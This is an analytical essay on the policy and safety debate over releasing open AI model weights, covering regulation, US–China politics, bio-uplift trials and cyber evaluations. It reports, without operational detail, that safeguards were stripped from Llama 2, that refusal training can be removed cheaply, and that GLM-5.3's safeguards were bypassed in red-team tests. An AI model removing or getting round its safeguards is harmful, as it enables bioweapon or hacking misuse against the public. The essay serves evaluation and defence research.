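Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares e/acc's fear of central control but also takes AI catastrophe seriously. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. He argues that the balance between attack and defence shapes how people live, and that Switzerland's mountains helped its people govern themselves by making the country easier to defend. He wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without anyone having to decide who the good guys are,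 such as air filters and fast vaccines against epidemics, or mathematically verified software against hackers.

Releasing a model's weights disperses power by letting people run it on a million computers, but a general-purpose model helps attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can release only its defensive capabilities. Dispersing power could also end up concentrating it, because if a small group can cause a disaster, frightened citizens may demand a government strong enough to watch everybody.

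Buterin tries to reconcile the two aims by placing controls on users and hardware instead. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he suggested making the users of AI legally liable for the harm they do with it, and perhaps also the owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. If that proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, which could together cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The signatures would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use them to favour particular users. In *Balance of power* (December 2025), he argued again that good defences, open to everyone, would weaken the case for concentrating power in the name of safety.

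Buterin's approach works if the defences are in place before dangerous models are released. He has no rule for a model that comes out while defences such as air filters are still being developed. A soft pause would slow the training of that model's successor, but people could still run small models at home.

### What free weights leave with the large firms

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker doubt that releasing weights disperses much power. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), later revised for *Nature*, they accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But they argue that a developer also needs computing power, data, workers to label it, and a way to reach customers, and large companies control most of these. Large companies also benefit from the free tools they release. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the standard software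 for building neural networks, so outsiders' work fits easily into those companies' products. Widder and his colleagues add that companies invoke openness to argue against regulation while their own position stays the same.

The best reply is that a customer can gain power without owning a data centre. If one host raises its prices, the customer can take the same model to another host or run it in-house. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models to their low cost and ease of fine-tuning. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight.

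Most OpenRouter customers use someone else's computers, however, so its rankings are better evidence of low prices than of self-hosting. The hardware needed for self-hosting varies widely with the model's size. Stored at four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill ten chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory needed to process text. A hospital group could buy that many chips, though most households couldn't.

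Open weights therefore give customers bargaining power and organisations with some money independence. They do not let either group train the next model. Widder and her co-authors are right about who can build AI, but they understate how much a choice of suppliers matters to everyone else.

### From a protest to a veto

In September 2023 the campaign group PauseAI protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights. A month later, as governments met in Britain for the first AI safety summit, Mozilla published a statement calling for openness to be a global priority. Its signatories, who included LeCun, admitted that people could misuse open models, but called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm.

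The dispute reached California's legislature in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Open-source advocates objected that a developer can't shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, and shouldn't be held responsible for what the stranger does to it. Legislators then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model. Many opponents thought the remaining liability would discourage releases.

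Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. Open developers had objected for a different reason, so his veto did not settle whether they were right about the bill.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several benchmarks at a much lower price. Some American officials had already spent a year wanting to limit Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who opposed regulation blocked those plans in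 2025, but some of these opponents had since left.

K3 revived the idea. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, that is, training K3 on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the New York Times, reports that officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

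The technology industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and a later copy lists about 270.

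Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website, denying that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's, which it could do in secret without releasing anything. He also fears, to a lesser degree, that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models. Banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would not prevent either outcome.

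| Issue | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Against | Against |
| Access, competition and customer control | Open weights improve all three | Largely agrees |
| Recalling released weights | Developers lose control of them | Agrees |
| Building safeguards | Easier when many people can examine a model | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Attackers may gain more, above all in biology |
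| Distillation | A normal technique; use targeted rules against unlawful extraction | Also wants targeted rules, but stresses a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Safety tests before release | Favour evaluation, without asking for compulsory tests | Compulsory for all sufficiently capable models |
| Chip sales to China | No position | Stop them, and the smuggling |

The deepest disagreement is about biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. The signatories argue mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender with the same model can find a flaw and fix it. Even if they are right about software, their argument may not apply to viruses.

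Amodei doesn't say what should happen when an open model fails a compulsory test. If the government can block its release, and nobody finds a way to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, compulsory testing would in practice ban the strongest open models. Scott Alexander points this out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

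Alexander is neutral, and says that most AI safety organisations have kept quiet too. He thinks open weights probably can't last, but he would wait for the first serious incident, when governments will act anyway. That would save political effort for the threat of a superintelligent AI that gives no warning. He accepts that waiting is risky, because AI might advance from slightly helping bioterrorists to helping them enormously before anyone attempts an attack. Waiting would also let attackers keep every model they had already downloaded, since a ban passed after the first attack would stop only new releases.

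Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business. The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately lobbied for limits on Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. Such lobbying would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's post if it went beyond chips and distillation. The signatories also had business interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, so Widder, West and Whittaker would have predicted their support. These motives are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they have no bearing on whether a defence against a virus can be ready in time.

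### Washington and Beijing since July

After the industry's protest, the White House dropped the idea of broad restrictions for the time being. In early August it finished a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government up to 30 days to review a powerful model before release. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers only closed models and disclaims any restriction on open ones after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people on the same exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to American companies' models. Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer in any case. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one lobbyist told Axios that the framework was "never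 going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

The White House did not publish the AI review framework, so the public can't check its wording. More than 25 organisations asked for its release in September, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had shown it to selected companies but left out most smaller and open-source developers.

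The exemption may not last. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by WIRED, says officials expected to include open models once those models matched the best closed ones. Some officials worried that businesses would distrust models without the government's approval, so the exemption could hurt the American open developers it was meant to spare. They also worried that a 30-day wait would slow those developers.

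*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a US House bill, introduced on 1 October, that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A proposed Senate defence bill would also cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. Neither bill was law in mid-October, and Zhou had found no Chinese model developer added to the Entity List over distillation.

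In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which was cheap and worked, so American carriers kept buying it after Congress warned against it. The report says the United States has no open-weight rival at the price and performance customers want, and recommends building one.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres to have a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Washington has so far done more about chips than about Amodei's other two requests, and it has not made safety testing compulsory.

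The House committee calls China's open releases a state strategy to make other countries dependent. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing is less settled on openness. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also for security, controllability and measures against loss of control. Webster infers that officials did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped its release. He doubts they fear dissidents using AI, because the state already watches the internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could turn them against open releases. They had not changed course by November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

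Webster also points out that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models, and that open weights let other people supply the computers to run the models. The November rule could leave those companies with fewer strong models but give them more reason to publish the ones they have.

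## How much danger does releasing weights add?

A company that runs a closed model can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests with separate filters and ban customers. It can also change the safeguards when somebody gets round them, or withdraw the model if the problem is serious enough. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies that other people run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the result for a model with dangerous abilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Companies that host an open model can still police their own customers, but a criminal can avoid them by running the model on private hardware. Most developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training cheaply.

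How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Nobody can recall BLOOM, and nobody has much reason to want to.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models would soon be too risky to release, at least at first. They accepted that openness had served software well. When someone reports a flaw in an ordinary program, its maintainers can usually write a patch. A flaw in a model is harder to fix, and the developer can't make people who already have the weights install the fix.

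GovAI's alternatives are meant to provide the benefits of openness separately. A developer can release a model in stages and check for problems before each new stage. It can give outside researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get, pay auditors, and reward people who report flaws. Companies could also let the public influence how they develop AI and share some of their profits, to spread power and money more widely. These measures could replace much of the scrutiny that open weights allow. They do little for a customer who wants a model that its supplier can't withdraw or reprice, because the developer still decides who gets access.

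### Marginal risk

A model can give harmful advice without adding any danger if a web search turns up the same advice. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models, the web and other existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) breaks into six steps:

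1. Specify the threat: who would use the model, and to do what.
2. Work out how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences cope with it.
4. Present evidence of what the released weights add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the danger. This lack of evidence doesn't mean the risks are small. People who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps. Kapoor and colleagues did think open image generators had clearly worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people.

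### The pandemic exercise and later trials

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the worst cases, in which a released model helps people obtain a virus that could start a pandemic. The team, which included the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, held a hackathon at which participants pretended to be terrorists seeking the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one with them removed. The version with safeguards usually refused, while the other gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. The team concluded that releasing more capable models in future, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents.

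The threat is specific enough to satisfy the first step of the framework, but the exercise fails the fourth because no group worked with web search alone. The result shows that a model without safeguards will answer, but not that its answers helped anyone more than a search engine would have. The exercise also did not test whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about later models. A search-only group in 2023 could not have shown whether that worry was justified, but it would have shown how much Llama 2 added to web search.

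Later trials included that comparison. In one Anthropic reported in May 2025, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

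Language models gave novices no clear advantage in a 2025 laboratory trial. The non-profit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on tasks that resembled parts of building a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. But the model users did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit.

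Together, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped novices much more with knowledge than with hands-on work. This is less reassuring now that open models have overtaken that generation. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 as equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

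The trials also compared AI with the web, but the risk of a release depends on how open models compare with closed ones too. In the computer-based study, about nine in ten novices given language models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If closed models provided it that easily, publishing an equally capable model would have added little danger. The difference between open and closed models is probably larger today. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

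### Small additions

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) based its July 2024 report, which President Biden had requested, on marginal risk. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, compare the evidence with thresholds, and prepare to act if a model crossed one.

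One objection to judging each release by its marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a terrible attack is 1%, and that each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first release takes it to 1.1%, which a regulator might well accept. Each later increase is proportionally the same, so the regulator might accept those too, but the chance would reach 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty.

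A regulator could instead compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2023. That would measure the total added risk, but the figure for the twentieth model would include dangers that blocking it could not remove, since the first nineteen would still be in circulation. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a developer deciding whether to release one model, but a government setting policy for all models also needs a limit on the total, and has to set it before the releases that would exceed it.

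### How far open models trail in hacking

Governments now do some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted, especially of models' hacking abilities. They track how long open models take to match the best closed ones, because defenders can use that time. People with access to the strongest closed model can look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

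In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

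Open models can partly make up for being weaker by being cheaper. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps only if the model can sometimes get through the hardest step.

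CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 equal in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits and stated no such purpose. Many legitimate security researchers make the same request, so a model can't easily tell them from attackers by the wording.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading closed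 models did so in about half the cases.

K3 can therefore sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself, if someone first gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders or alarms, and its designers had left a route open, so the result is better evidence about neglected office networks than about banks.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to be better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai then released the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations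 to register before they can use their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that critics doubt such protections can last after release. The doubts seem justified, because people who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring that Z.ai uses on its own service.

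Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to want other tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

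Anthropic had restricted access to its model Mythos Preview since April. Its Project Glasswing programme let trusted defenders use Mythos first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues say that comparable models are now available to everyone. That may be slightly premature. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If he is right, GLM-5.3 matched the models of early 2026, which predate Mythos.

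Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn a few software makers, but not enough to protect most of the software's users. The maker has to write a patch, and then every hospital and small firm that uses the software has to install it. Verizon's 2024 data breach report found that after patches became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The months between closed and open models gave defenders far more time than Z.ai's delay did, but only defenders whom Anthropic or OpenAI had given access could use all of it.

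Z.ai argues for release on the grounds that small security teams and open-source developers need good tools too. The signatories of July's industry letter made the same argument. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can now use GLM-5.3 to search it for flaws. Whether that outweighs the help to attackers depends partly on how quickly people install the fixes. The argument is weaker for biology, as Amodei said in his reply to the letter.

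### Safeguards built to survive release

A developer could worry less about releasing a model that had never learned dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology before training. They first searched every document for suspicious terms, and more than 90% passed without further checks. In one version, a small language model then read some of the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

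Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The filtered models performed much worse on topics that stood in for bioweapons knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The filtering remained effective through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

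That is a large improvement in tamper resistance, but an attack is still cheap. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, the longest of those attacks needs about 1.2×10¹⁹ operations, which would take under nine hours on the chip assumed earlier and cost about $17. An attacker with more money and more text could run a longer attack, though gathering suitable text is a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation.

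A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with exam questions, and the models were small. A larger model might work out more of the missing material from the biology it still knows.

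Filtering also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio, Anthropic and others, describes a method called GRAM, meant to avoid this by storing different kinds of knowledge in different parts of one model. GRAM adds small modules to the network for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. The virology module always learns from training text about virology, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. Deleting a module after training removes most of what the model knows about that subject.

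Roland and colleagues score each version by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on a subject equally well. In an experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep, which means it matched an ordinary model 95% of the way through training. On one topic it was supposed to lose, it scored 0.61, while a model trained with that topic filtered out scored 0.65. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a subject had a larger effect on larger models. One training run can also supply many versions, so GRAM needed a fifth as much training as five filtered models.

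GRAM's resistance to tampering has been tested less severely. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the lost knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of it. They designed GRAM for companies that want to offer different model abilities to different customers. A developer could also publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model on its own service for approved laboratories. That would protect the public only as long as nobody could cheaply rebuild the missing module.

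Moonshot tried something similar to filtering in a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

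Filtering training data works less well for hacking than for virology. A model that can write and debug complicated software has already learned most of what it needs to find security flaws, and no developer wants to remove that skill. Filtering looks more useful for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is narrower and most customers would never miss it.

### OpenAI's retreat and return

OpenAI has taken both sides of this argument. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The fear was premature for GPT-2, but the staged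 release delayed the full model by only nine months and gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions.

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service in 2020, and later kept even the size of GPT-4 secret. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly, citing competition as well as safety. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

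OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, after postponing it for more safety tests. It had filtered some dangerous biology out of the training data. It also assumed that someone would try to adapt the model for harmful uses, so its researchers trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even these did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology.

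OpenAI used a fixed limit as well as a marginal comparison, which partly answers the worry about small additions. The test is more informative than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, because it measures what the model can do once the refusals are removed. But it could measure only what OpenAI's researchers knew how to do in the summer of 2025. Attackers can later combine the same weights with better search tools and agent software, and if that takes the model past the limit, OpenAI can't recall the weights.
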